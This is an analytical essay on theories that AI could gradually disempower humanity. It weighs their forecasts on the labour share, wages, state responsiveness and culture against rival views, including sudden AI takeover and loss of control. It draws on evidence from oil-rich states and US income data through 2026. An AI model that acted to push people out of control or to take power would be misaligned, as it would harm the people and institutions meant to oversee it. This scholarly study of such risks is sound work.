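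The two theories differ over who gains. Drago and Laine expect people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces most labour to keep a permanent advantage, as Laine argued in an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) Kulveit and colleagues also consider that power might pass to the AI systems themselves. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not protect people, since English landowners started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. The same core can therefore produce opposite forecasts about today's rich, and supporters could not fairly count both outcomes as successes.

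The core does not fit the "accumulative" account that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On this account, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience, until some shock sets off a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a story set in 2035. Fake videos have made it nearly impossible to tell what is true, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and AI-designed investments have made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

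In Kasirzadeh's account, people lose control because the systems they rely on break down. The end comes suddenly, and it can come while institutions still need people as much as ever and the labour share has not fallen. Kasirzadeh shares with Kulveit and colleagues the belt assumption that trouble in one system spreads to others. *Why do we need social singularity?* reasonably places both accounts in one family of gradual scenarios, but they have different cores. If AI-driven cyberattacks did black out three continents, this would support Kasirzadeh's account but not the dependence claim.

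Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it makes the account more realistic, and she recommends computer simulations to refine it. Simulations could help, but a model with many interacting parts can fit many histories. Such a model would test the account only if the modellers fixed the model's settings before comparing it with new events.

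### Three rival views

Supporters of three other views would dispute at least some of the forecasts of gradual disempowerment.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and a growing proportion of human work to consist of controlling it. In slides on the same subject, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and says that everything about labour will change "yet mostly stay the same". They present this as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it.

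A second view is that people will keep their influence because they will own the AI. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin suggested to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will go to people, who will be richer and in a sense more powerful than before. In a related argument quoted by Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen points out that any one person already has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, yet societies rarely unite to exploit someone. He expects "checks and balances forever", with or without AI. Cowen's argument directly challenges the dependence claim, since it suggests that people can be safe without much bargaining power.

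Duvenaud answers that English aristocrats and kings also owned a great deal before industrialisation and still lost most of their power. He admits he has no decisive argument that people would fail to keep a small share of the income forever. Mowshowitz adds that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because those who do will outperform the rest, a premise that Kulveit and colleagues do not state. The dispute with Cowen depends heavily on this premise, because ownership protects people only if owners can still give orders without losing to competitors.

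The third rival is sudden takeover, which Kasirzadeh calls the "decisive" hypothesis and defines in terms of abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or permanently reduce its potential. Someone who expects this need not hold any particular view about wages, taxes or culture in the years beforehand.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each seem "tautological" to the people who hold them. They also found it strange that disappointment with one new model, GPT-5, had moved readers towards their view. News about what AI can do seldom settles the disagreement between these worldviews, because supporters of each can expect AI to improve. They disagree more about what institutions will do with it.

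### Five forecasts

**The labour share falls.** According to the competition claim, firms use AI wherever it is cheaper than people, so money that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI systems, computer chips and power stations. Workers replaced by earlier machines found new kinds of work, so the forecast also assumes that AI will be different. Kulveit and colleagues think it may be, because AI could do the new work too. If so, the labour share tends towards zero. A basic income would not stop the fall, since it is not pay for work. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital.

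This forecast relies on the competition claim but not on the dependence claim. Cowen could accept the forecast and still expect institutions to serve people. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slower change and more new work for people, so an early, steep fall would count against their view.

**AI makes a rising share of spending decisions.** The competition claim implies that firms will hand over decisions about investment and suppliers once AI can make those decisions better and faster. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

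A rise in these numbers would not by itself distinguish the theories, because supporters of the rival views can also expect people to delegate routine decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect AI to develop gradually into something like AGI that can substitute for people in much of what they do. On that reading, even the normal-technology view allows a great deal of delegation. It would be more useful to find out whether people can take decisions back. If owners regularly overrule their AI systems and their firms do not suffer, that would count against the competition claim.

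In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise and then collapse as the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. One interpretation is that machines initially make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too few of these tasks are left to keep workers in demand.

Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions for a while. The labour share is

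*s* = *wL* / *Y*

where *w* is the average wage, *L* is the amount of work people do and *Y* is national income. Suppose that *s* is 60 per cent to begin with. If wages double, national income triples and people work as much as before, *s* becomes 60 × 2/3, or 40 per cent. Workers are twice as well paid but receive a much smaller part of the total.

The order in which wages rise and fall depends on the assumed pace of automation. Drago and Laine reproduce results by Korinek and Suh, the economists whose work inspired this model. Korinek and Suh also studied a case in which automation advances quickly and then stalls, causing wages to fall sharply first and recover later. Both sequences are compatible with the core, so a supporter has to choose one and commit to it. It would also help to state how much work AI must be able to do before wages start to fall, since no number of years of rising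 wages could refute a forecast that wages will rise and then collapse at some unspecified time.

Drago and Laine quote one estimate with dates. The researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence level at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. His reasons are economic and don't depend on how institutions treat people they don't need. A vast supply of AI workers could make capital scarcer than labour, landowners could take a growing share of output, and machines can work for less than it costs to feed a person.

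**States respond less to their citizens.** This forecast depends on every step of the argument. As governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and automate their offices, police and armies, they need their citizens less. According to the dependence claim, they will then make less effort to do what citizens want.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They say the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues begin to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But this measures how much a government depends on its people, not how it treats them, and Drago and Laine say Norway's citizens have benefited greatly from oil. A large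 change in revenue would only create the conditions for testing the dependence claim.

Kulveit and colleagues list as indicators the complexity of legislation, the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic procedures influence outcomes. Only the last indicator measures how responsive governments are to citizens. Laws could become more complex for many reasons, and officials might use AI to serve the public better. Drago and Laine make a more specific forecast, that governments will lose their reason to fund schools even if parents still want human teachers.

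In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud also forecast that politicians will promise to keep people in charge and then fail to do so, whichever party wins, because competition constrains them. He also expects states to restrict protest once perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of people have a lot of free time. Political scientists could compare restrictions on protest with employment levels across countries.

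**Machines make and select culture.** As AI systems produce, recommend and read more of the content that circulates, ideas that are easy for AI to copy spread more readily, even if those ideas don't benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people, how common and deep human-AI relationships are, and changes in how culture spreads.

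Growth in machine-made content is a weak test of the theories, because anyone who expects AI to become cheap should expect it too. The more distinctive forecast is that some ideas will keep spreading among AI systems after people have lost interest in those ideas or been harmed by them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in how people use AI in practice. It distinguishes the disempowerment of particular people in particular situations from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be connected if teams of people and AI produced work that departed from human values but outcompeted people working alone. Counting troubling conversations would therefore do little to test the theory without evidence on whether competition favors such teams.

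The table compares the five forecasts with what the rival views suggest. Proponents of those views have seldom discussed these exact measures, so many entries are inferences from their general positions.

| Forecast of gradual disempowerment | AI as a normal technology | Owning capital preserves influence | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labour share falls towards zero | Slow change over decades, with new work for people | It may fall, but people receive the profits | No particular path before the takeover |
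| AI makes a rising share of spending decisions | More delegation, with people supervising | More delegation, but owners can overrule AI | More delegation is possible and could make a takeover easier |
| Wages rise and then collapse | No general collapse | A collapse is possible, but investments replace pay | No particular path before the takeover |
| States respond less to citizens they no longer need | No general decline | No general decline while people own the AI | No decline is necessary before the takeover |
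| Machines make and select culture, including ideas that people do not want | Much machine-made content, with people in control | Owners and customers decide what spreads | No particular path before the takeover |

### Measures without thresholds

Kulveit and colleagues say which way they expect their indicators to move, but not how far or how fast. They leave it to future research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised" and to work out how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Kasirzadeh also does not specify her critical thresholds. Without thresholds, a supporter could count any small movement as confirmation, and a critic could dismiss even a large one as too small.

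*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). So far the scale is only a notation, because the score depends on which forms of influence count. The score also does not show how influence is divided among people. A low score at one time would not establish permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. An observer could therefore measure the loss years before knowing whether it was permanent.

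Duvenaud accepts much of this criticism. In the interview with Wiblin, he calls claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" very vague and hard to turn into measurements. He says his co-author Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting company Metaculus, is developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index with others.

Duvenaud is also working on a way to test forecasting methods against the past. He and a few colleagues want to train a language model only on text written up to 1930 and ask it how likely various headlines from 1940 are. If a method of questioning the model gives accurate answers, they can use it to ask a model trained on text up to 2025 about 2035. Good results would give some reason to trust the method, but would not show that it works in a world where AI can replace people, since history contains no such period.

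### The forecasts that separate the theories

Large, early falls in wages or the labour share could distinguish gradual disempowerment from the normal-technology view, but not from the view that people will stay influential because they own capital. Better tests concern what happens while or after people lose their economic role.

One such test compares governments, like the risky forecast about school spending in the earlier worked example. The dependence claim implies that democracies that no longer need their citizens' work and taxes will respond less to public opinion than similar democracies that do, even though elections continue. Someone who thinks votes and laws are the main reason governments respond to the public would expect little difference.

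Comparing companies could test the claim that ownership preserves control. Some owners will probably insist on approving important decisions themselves, while others will let AI systems act alone. If the cautious firms keep their customers and investors, owners can stay in charge. If they steadily lose them, people may own almost everything and still have little say in what happens. This comparison could begin well before AI has replaced most workers.

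Gradual disempowerment is harder to separate from sudden takeover, because both could happen. The gradual theories imply that people can lose influence even where every AI system does what its owner or user wants. Mowshowitz emphasises that they require no rebellion, disobedience or collusion among AI systems. Clear cases of people losing influence to obedient AI would support the gradual theories, and a takeover theory does not predict such cases. But a takeover might end the test early. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure to control AI or a much faster takeover.

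The worst outcomes may also come late. Duvenaud expects people to live comfortably, possibly for a long time, while the machine economy grows. They would have to compete with machines for land, power or some other basic resource only once it ran short. Decades of comfort would not refute his forecast of absolute disempowerment, so early tests have to focus on relative disempowerment.

### Critch's dated forecast

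Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has published unusually definite numbers. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would create AGI before the end of 2029. He then divided the future into three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out | 35% | 28 points of this before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
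| People gradually hand control to AGI and die out | 50% | 40 points of this between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
| Humanity survives | 15% | |

Critch confirmed in replies on the LessWrong version of the post that the first two outcomes do not overlap. His numbers therefore imply that if people avoid losing control of the first AGI systems, they still have about a 77 per cent (50/65) chance of dying out gradually. Duvenaud's figure is less useful for testing the theory. He told Wiblin there was a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, but did not say how much of it would come from gradual disempowerment.

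Critch calls the gradual route "industrial dehumanization", in which companies automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and this economy eventually kills people through pollution, the exhaustion of resources or war. He goes beyond the proposed core by expecting between 1 and 10 per cent of people to accept the change willingly. Some would do so because they want AI to replace humanity, and others because they care more about their own goals.

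Critch's forecast will have failed if people are still alive in 2051, though he left a 15 per cent chance of survival. Several parts of it can be checked sooner, including the arrival of AGI by the end of 2029, if judges agree beforehand on what counts as AGI. Critch also estimates, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. An anonymous survey could test this estimate now, although the results would be evidence about his explanation and not about the dependence claim.

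Critch's forecast about industries is the most useful one to check. He contrasts a "machine economy", which includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, with a "human economy" of health care, farming, education, entertainment and care for the environment. He expects the machine economy to flourish while the human economy languishes, and he mentions the possible elimination of the health care industry in the 2030s. The forecast is risky because health care has taken a growing share of spending in many rich countries for decades. Statisticians could check the forecast year by year.

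A test would have to measure more than industries' shares of the economy. Mines and freight companies also serve people, and one reader on LessWrong objected that comparing industries in this way was suspiciously abstract. In a separate comment there, a reader raised the possibility that machines will scale up so easily that anything specific to humans soon looks tiny by comparison. In that case, health care could shrink as a share of the economy while treating more patients than ever, which would fit relative disempowerment. But Critch's forecast of extinction requires the human industries to decline in absolute terms, so that people receive less food and medical care.

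## Does history support the claim that institutions serve the people they need?

Critch's forecast will take decades to play out, but the dependence claim, which is part of the proposed hard core, also has implications for the past. If it is true, governments that came to need their people less should have become less responsive to them. Political scientists have debated a closely related prediction for decades, mostly using evidence about oil.

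### Bargaining over taxes and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues borrow Charles Tilly's account of European states, in which rulers bargain with their subjects. A ruler who wants to fight wars needs money and soldiers, and most of both must come from the population. People can hide their property, refuse to pay or rebel, and forcing every one of them to cooperate takes a lot of resources. Rulers therefore offer concessions, some of which grow into lasting institutions such as parliaments.

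Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to political rights, which help a state raise a motivated army, and to public education. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later.

These cases fit the claim, but others do not. Slave plantations depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people but did not serve them. Many states have conscripted soldiers without giving them a vote. Institutions seem to serve the people they need only when those people can withhold what the institution needs, and when forcing them would be harder than bargaining with them. Adding these conditions makes the dependence claim more plausible, but it then predicts less, because forecasting how a government will treat its people also requires knowing how easily it can coerce them.

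Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that states provide universal public education because they depend on their citizens. But Paglayan's 2022 article, *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that central governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars and similar violence in order to teach children to obey. This supports the claim that governments built schools because they needed something from the population. It is also evidence against the claim that this need made them serve people, since the schools were meant to control people rather than give them what they wanted. If a government with automated police closed such schools, people would lose an education, but not one that their bargaining power had won.

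### Oil money and democracy

Rentier states offer a more direct test because they get much of their income from sources other than their citizens. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the modern idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with large payments from foreigners could expand without taxing its people, and could use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

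Most of the early research was about the Middle East, where nearly every oil-rich government had been authoritarian since independence. The reason might have been oil or the region's history or culture, so Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its fuel exports, as a share of national output, predicted its rating five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the group of rich Western countries and the country's earlier rating.

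Ross found that reliance on oil exports predicted less democracy. Reliance as heavy as Kuwait's or Nigeria's in 1995 lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. The effect also held outside the Middle East, but it shrank by about 60 per cent when Ross allowed for other distinctive features of the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula. It was larger in poor countries than rich ones, and he noted that big oil discoveries had done no discernible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

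A link between oil and autocracy does not by itself support the dependence claim, because an oil-rich ruler may still need the public's cooperation but have more money to buy it or more soldiers to compel it. Ross tried to separate these explanations, and his test of taxation is the closest to Tilly's argument. For 104 countries, he measured the percentage of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. Countries where this figure was ten percentage points higher scored about 0.2 points higher on democracy. Including taxes in the calculation also reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, which suggests that low taxation explains a small part of that effect.

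However, the effect of taxes faded quickly. Ross found a clear effect when he used the previous year's taxes, but it was not statistically significant when he used taxes from two or three years earlier. He concluded that people respond to a tax rise immediately or not at all. That resembles a protest more than the lasting bargain Tilly described. The measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on companies, so it cannot show what happens when a government moves from taxing wages to taxing profits, which is the change that matters for AI.

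### Two centuries of data

Comparisons between countries can mislead because oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that nobody has measured. One remedy is a "fixed-effects" model, which removes lasting differences between countries by measuring how each one changes over time. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used such a model.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this their central objection. They also pointed out that a country's reliance on natural resources may itself be a result of its politics. They assembled data going back to 1800 and looked first at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight of them, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher. In 19 it tended to be higher, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Using statistical models,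 some of which covered 163 countries up to 2006, they found no general tendency for resources to hold democracy back. Menaldo (2016), in *The Institutions Curse*, argued that countries with weak institutions fail to build modern, diversified economies and so fall back on oil and minerals, which are then blamed for the results of bad government.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They first objected that Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared resource-rich countries with their own past. Those countries had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had become much more so. A doctor would make the same mistake by concluding that a drug was harmless because patients improved slightly on it, when similar patients who did not take it had recovered.

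Their second objection was that oil's political effect had changed. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, with most seizures between 1973 and 1976. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the seizures raised governments' share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Two centuries of data therefore include about 175 years in which governments seldom received most of the profits and about 30 in which they did.

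The annual chance that a country would become a democracy shows the difference:

| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers (over $100 per person) | Major producers (over $500 per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

After 1980, countries that did not produce oil became more than twice as likely to democratise. Oil producers saw no similar increase, though their chances of democratising did not fall much either.

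Andersen and Ross then added a break to the fixed-effects model that Haber and Menaldo had used. In simplified form, the effect of oil on the yearly change in a country's democracy score is

effect = *b*₁ + *b*₂ × *P*

where *P* is 0 up to the break and 1 after it. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the effect is for each extra $1,000 of oil income per person. With the break at 1980, *b*₁ was 0.048 and *b*₂ was −0.147. Oil's effect was therefore slightly positive before the break and −0.099 after it. The change between the periods was statistically significant, but the later effect was not. With the break at 1984, the later effect was −0.292, and it was significant.

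They tried every second year from 1976 to 1990 as the break and found a significant negative effect for each break from 1982 onwards. The pattern therefore holds for several break dates, but its size is uncertain. In a related model, an increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowered the score over five years by one point with a break in 1980 and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984.

### Did the added condition predict anything new?

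Andersen and Ross saved the oil theory from an apparent failure by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, that oil holds back democracy only where the government controls the money. Lakatos wanted critics to examine this kind of addition. The condition fits the existing programme, since Mahdavy had defined rentier states in 1970 by payments that went directly to the state. It also adds content to the theory, because it implies that oil's effect should have begun at different times in different countries, as each government took control of its oil industry.

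That would have been a demanding test, and Andersen and Ross did not carry it out. They thought the transfer of control had often taken five or ten years and was hard to date. They acknowledged that they could not prove it was the cause without more reliable data on nationalisation. In 2014 their explanation fitted a pattern in existing data, but its most distinctive prediction had not been confirmed.

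Cullen Hendrix offered another explanation for the same pattern in *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018). He pointed out that the effect grew stronger in the 1990s, when average oil income per person was at its lowest since the 1950s. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had propped up many dictatorships that had little oil. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its support ended, Western aid to some regions fell, and donors increasingly attached democratic conditions to the rest. Dictators without oil then had to give way, while those with oil could hold on. In oil-rich Azerbaijan, the Aliyev family took power after a coup and kept it through patronage, electoral fraud and intimidation. In neighbouring Georgia, Eduard Shevardnadze also tried to extend his rule but resigned in 2003 after mass protests.

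Andersen and Ross's estimates are largest for breaks in the mid-1980s, which favours an earlier cause than the end of the Cold War. But those estimates also include the 1990s, so they do not rule out Hendrix's explanation. His explanation competes with nationalisation but is partly compatible with the dependence claim, because foreign aid, like oil, lets a ruler govern without taxing the population. The dependence claim does not cover the democratic conditions on aid, which worked through pressure from abroad rather than through the ruler's need for citizens.

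Falling oil production offers a better test. If oil money frees governments from needing their people, losing it should make them more responsive again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. They followed each country's democracy score from ten years before the peak to twenty years after it and subtracted the general trend among the 36.

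The scores followed that trend until the peak and then began to rise above it. After 15 years they were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale. Government revenue fell after the peak, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections became more competitive, as we would expect if the theory were right. The change was less impressive when compared with countries that had no oil. Countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind the countries without oil, and after the peak they mostly stopped falling further behind.

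This prediction was novel because nobody had used these events to build the theory, and Andersen and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of the question. The result is also hard to explain on Menaldo's view, since an ageing oil field should not repair a country's institutions. It could still be a coincidence, because something else may have changed in these countries at about the same time.

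The result is weaker evidence for the condition that Andersen and Ross added in 2014. Any version of the oil theory predicts that democracy will recover when the money goes. The added condition also predicts that the recovery should be weak or absent in countries that peaked before governments took control. Andersen and colleagues found a statistically significant rise of about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and a rise of about 8 points, which was not significant, for those that peaked earlier. The difference is in the predicted direction, but one group has 22 countries and the other 14, and finding a significant rise in only one group does not establish that the two differ. By Lakatos's standard, the research on oil has made some progress, but the condition about nationalisation has contributed only a little to it.

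Smith and Waldner would dispute even that. They argue that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the evidence for it disappears when researchers correct for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. They note that oil producers in Latin America became democratic and that oil may have helped some new democracies become established. They also call the resource curse "a moving target", because researchers replaced broad early claims with narrower ones about particular periods and kinds of regime. This narrowing is ad hoc if it merely limits the claim to places where researchers have already found the effect.

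### From oil to AI

Kulveit and colleagues used rentier states as one of their examples, so the link between oil and autocracy cannot count as a novel success for gradual disempowerment. The recovery after the oil peak is a better candidate, because one can arrive at the dependence claim without it. It gives the claim moderate support, at least for governments that were already authoritarian.

Applying this evidence to AI requires further assumptions, including one about who receives the money. Oil fields can't move, and a government that owns the national oil company can sell the oil itself. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be more like the oil states of the 1950s, which taxed powerful foreign firms, and Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil held back democracy in that period. Few countries produced much oil then, so the comparison is weak. But it suggests that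 the forecast for states depends on how much of the profit from AI they can capture. If the companies keep most of it, they may gain power instead.

Another assumption is that established democracies would react as dictatorships have. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil helped autocracies survive but had no average effect on democracies. This fits poorly with a theory that expects elections in rich democracies to lose their real influence. Perhaps citizens' bargaining power helps to create democratic institutions, which can then last without it. Norway is the obvious example, though its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its people to work.

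Kulveit and colleagues could reply that oil revenue replaces only taxes. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, and AI could also replace them. If so, the record of oil states understates the danger. This is a reasonable inference from the dependence claim, but data on oil states cannot test it, because all of their governments still depended on many people.

Oil states also suggest what life might be like under a government that needs its taxpayers less. Ross found no sign that poor schooling explained the lack of democracy in resource-rich countries. One of his interpretations is that their governments use resource revenue to pay for generous education and health care while discouraging dissent. That closely resembles relative disempowerment. But this interpretation counts against Drago and Laine's forecast that governments will lose their reason to fund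 schools, since these governments needed their citizens' taxes less and could still choose to educate them.

None of this evidence shows that disempowerment would be permanent. The countries that Andersen and colleagues studied became more democratic when their oil declined, so the loss of influence was at least partly reversible. Supporters can answer that AI, unlike oil, will not run out, so there would be no similar decline to bring about a recovery. But that is a claim about the future of AI, and the history of oil provides no evidence for it.

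Gradual disempowerment theories also claim that disempowerment would be global, and no historical case comes close to that. Oil-rich autocracies have always shared the world with governments that depended on their people, and some of those governments put pressure on dictators elsewhere. In 2003, for example, Georgians protested against disputed elections that had also drawn international condemnation. If every major government stopped needing its citizens at about the same time, there might be nobody left to apply such pressure.

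## How have the forecasts fared since 2025?

We can learn from history what governments did when they needed less of their people's money, but we need current data to tell whether AI is making people less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, so by December 2026 we could compare their forecasts with almost two years of evidence. The American labour share has fallen, as they expected. No forecast has clearly failed, but none gave a figure or date that could have been proved wrong by now.

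| Forecast | First published | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labour share falls towards zero | January 2025 | Employees' share of US income fell 1.8 points, to 49.6% | Right direction, but rival views allow it too |
| Wages rise and then collapse | January 2025 | Pay rose slightly less than prices over the past year | Uninformative, because the forecast has no dates |
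| Firms hire fewer junior staff, then dismiss those they have (Drago and Laine) | 2025 | US hiring slowed sharply | Uninformative so far, because immigration fell too |
| "Machine" industries flourish while "human" ones languish (Critch) | 2024 | Little shift between US industries up to 2024 | Not yet due |
| People form deeper ties with AI and defer to it more | January 2025, as something to measure | Severe cases are rare, but became more common in one sample | Uninformative |
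| States respond less to citizens they no longer need | January 2025 | Governments still need their citizens | Not yet testable |

The theory also forecasts that AI will make more spending decisions and produce more of culture, but the rival views allow both.

### How far the labour share has fallen

American employees received 51.4 per cent of gross domestic income in pay and benefits in 2024 and 50.9 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that workers, businesses and others earn from production in the country. In the third quarter of 2026, the employees' share was 49.6 per cent, according to Commerce Department data reported in Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The share fell by 1.8 points in about two years, and at that pace it would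 take more than half a century to reach zero.

It is tempting to compare 49.6 per cent with the figure of about 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues gave, and to conclude that workers have lost ten points. But the two figures measure different things. Kulveit and colleagues relied on the Penn World Table, an international database that also counts part of what self-employed people earn. A self-employed plumber's income is partly a return on the van and tools and partly pay for the plumber's work. Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer (2015), in *The Next Generation of the Penn World Table*, explain that where a country reports such income separately, they divide it in the same proportions as other income. If *C* is employees' compensation, *M* is the income of the self-employed and *Y* is national income, the labour share is then

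*s* = *C* / (*Y* − *M*)

Suppose that employees earn $52 of every $100 and the self-employed earn $8. Employees receive 52 per cent of the total, but this formula gives a labour share of 52/(100 − 8), or 56.5 per cent.

The real figures differ by a similar amount:

| Measure for the United States | 1970 | 2000 | 2019 | 2023 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income | 58.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
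| Labour share in the Penn World Table | 64.9% | 63.7% | 59.2% | 56.8% | – |

In 2023 the two measures were 5.3 points apart, so about half of the apparent ten-point loss comes from the change in definition. Employees' compensation has not reached 60 per cent in any year since the official series began in 1929.

The data also weaken a premise of the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the labour share had been "remarkably stable" for over a century. The Penn World Table's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026) starts only in 1950, and its figure for the United States fell almost seven percentage points between 2000 and 2023.

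That drop allows a rough check on another step in their reasoning. They argue that a falling labour share will reduce what households can buy unless governments redistribute far more income than they ever have. Yet by their own account consumer spending has stayed near 70 per cent of national output. Investment income, government benefits and borrowing can all keep households spending when pay falls behind. This suggests that the labour share can fall some way before firms have much less reason to make what households want, but it does not refute the argument, because a drop of seven points is small compared with a fall to zero.

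### Most of the fall came before AI

An earlier release of the official series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), goes back to 1929, when employees received 49.5 per cent of gross domestic income. Their share peaked at 58.4 per cent in 1970 and has mostly declined since, falling 6.7 points by 2022 and another 2.1 points after that. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so about three-quarters of the decline came before most people had used a chatbot like it.

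The labour share also fell in many countries besides the United States. Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer found in 2015 that it had declined in 89 of the 127 countries they could measure.

The recent fall is steep, but the American share fell more steeply between 2008 and 2010, by 2.3 points, and between 2020 and 2022, by 2.9 points. Both earlier falls followed a jump during a recession, when profits shrink faster than pay. The fall since 2024 did not follow such a jump, which is some reason to look for a new cause.

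A forecast that the share would keep falling was safe. The share fell in 17 of the 25 years from 2001 to 2025, rose in six and stayed the same in two, so someone with no theory who predicted a fall every year would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

Official revisions complicate the scoring further. In December 2025 the published figures were 51.7 per cent for 2022, 51.8 for 2023 and 51.9 for 2024, a slight rise over the first two years of ChatGPT. By September 2026 statisticians had revised the last two figures to 51.5 and 51.4, turning the rise into a slight fall. The figure of 49.6 per cent may change too. A forecaster who wants a fair test should therefore name the series and the release that will be used to score the forecast.

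### Other explanations for the fall

Economists had explanations for the long decline before anyone blamed AI. The Hindustan Times article, by Justin Lahart of the Wall Street Journal, lists cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of highly productive "superstar" firms that employ relatively few people. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, told Lahart that the main cause is workers' lack of leverage to raise their pay. This is awkward for the dependence claim because workers can lose bargaining power when their union shrinks or when buyers can import cheaper goods, even if their employers need them as much as before.

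Part of the decline also comes from how income is classified. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimate that tax changes explain about a third of the drop in the labour share of corporate income since 2000, as the economist Jared Bernstein reports in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* The changes encouraged many doctors, lawyers and financiers to take their earnings as business profit instead of salary, so statisticians now count less of what they earn as pay, even though their work did not change.

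The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in June, asked whether the latest fall differs from earlier ones. Its economists separated two ways in which a national share can fall. If industry *i* produces a fraction *wᵢ* of the economy's output and pays out a fraction *sᵢ* of its own output to workers, the national share is

*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

*S* can fall because industries pay workers a smaller share of their output (*sᵢ* falls) or because industries that pay workers a low share grow relative to the rest (*wᵢ* changes). Suppose an economy contains only hospitals, which pay 70 per cent of their output to workers, and chipmakers, which pay 30 per cent. If chipmakers grow from a tenth of the economy to a fifth, the overall share falls from 66 to 62 per cent, even though neither industry has changed the share it pays.

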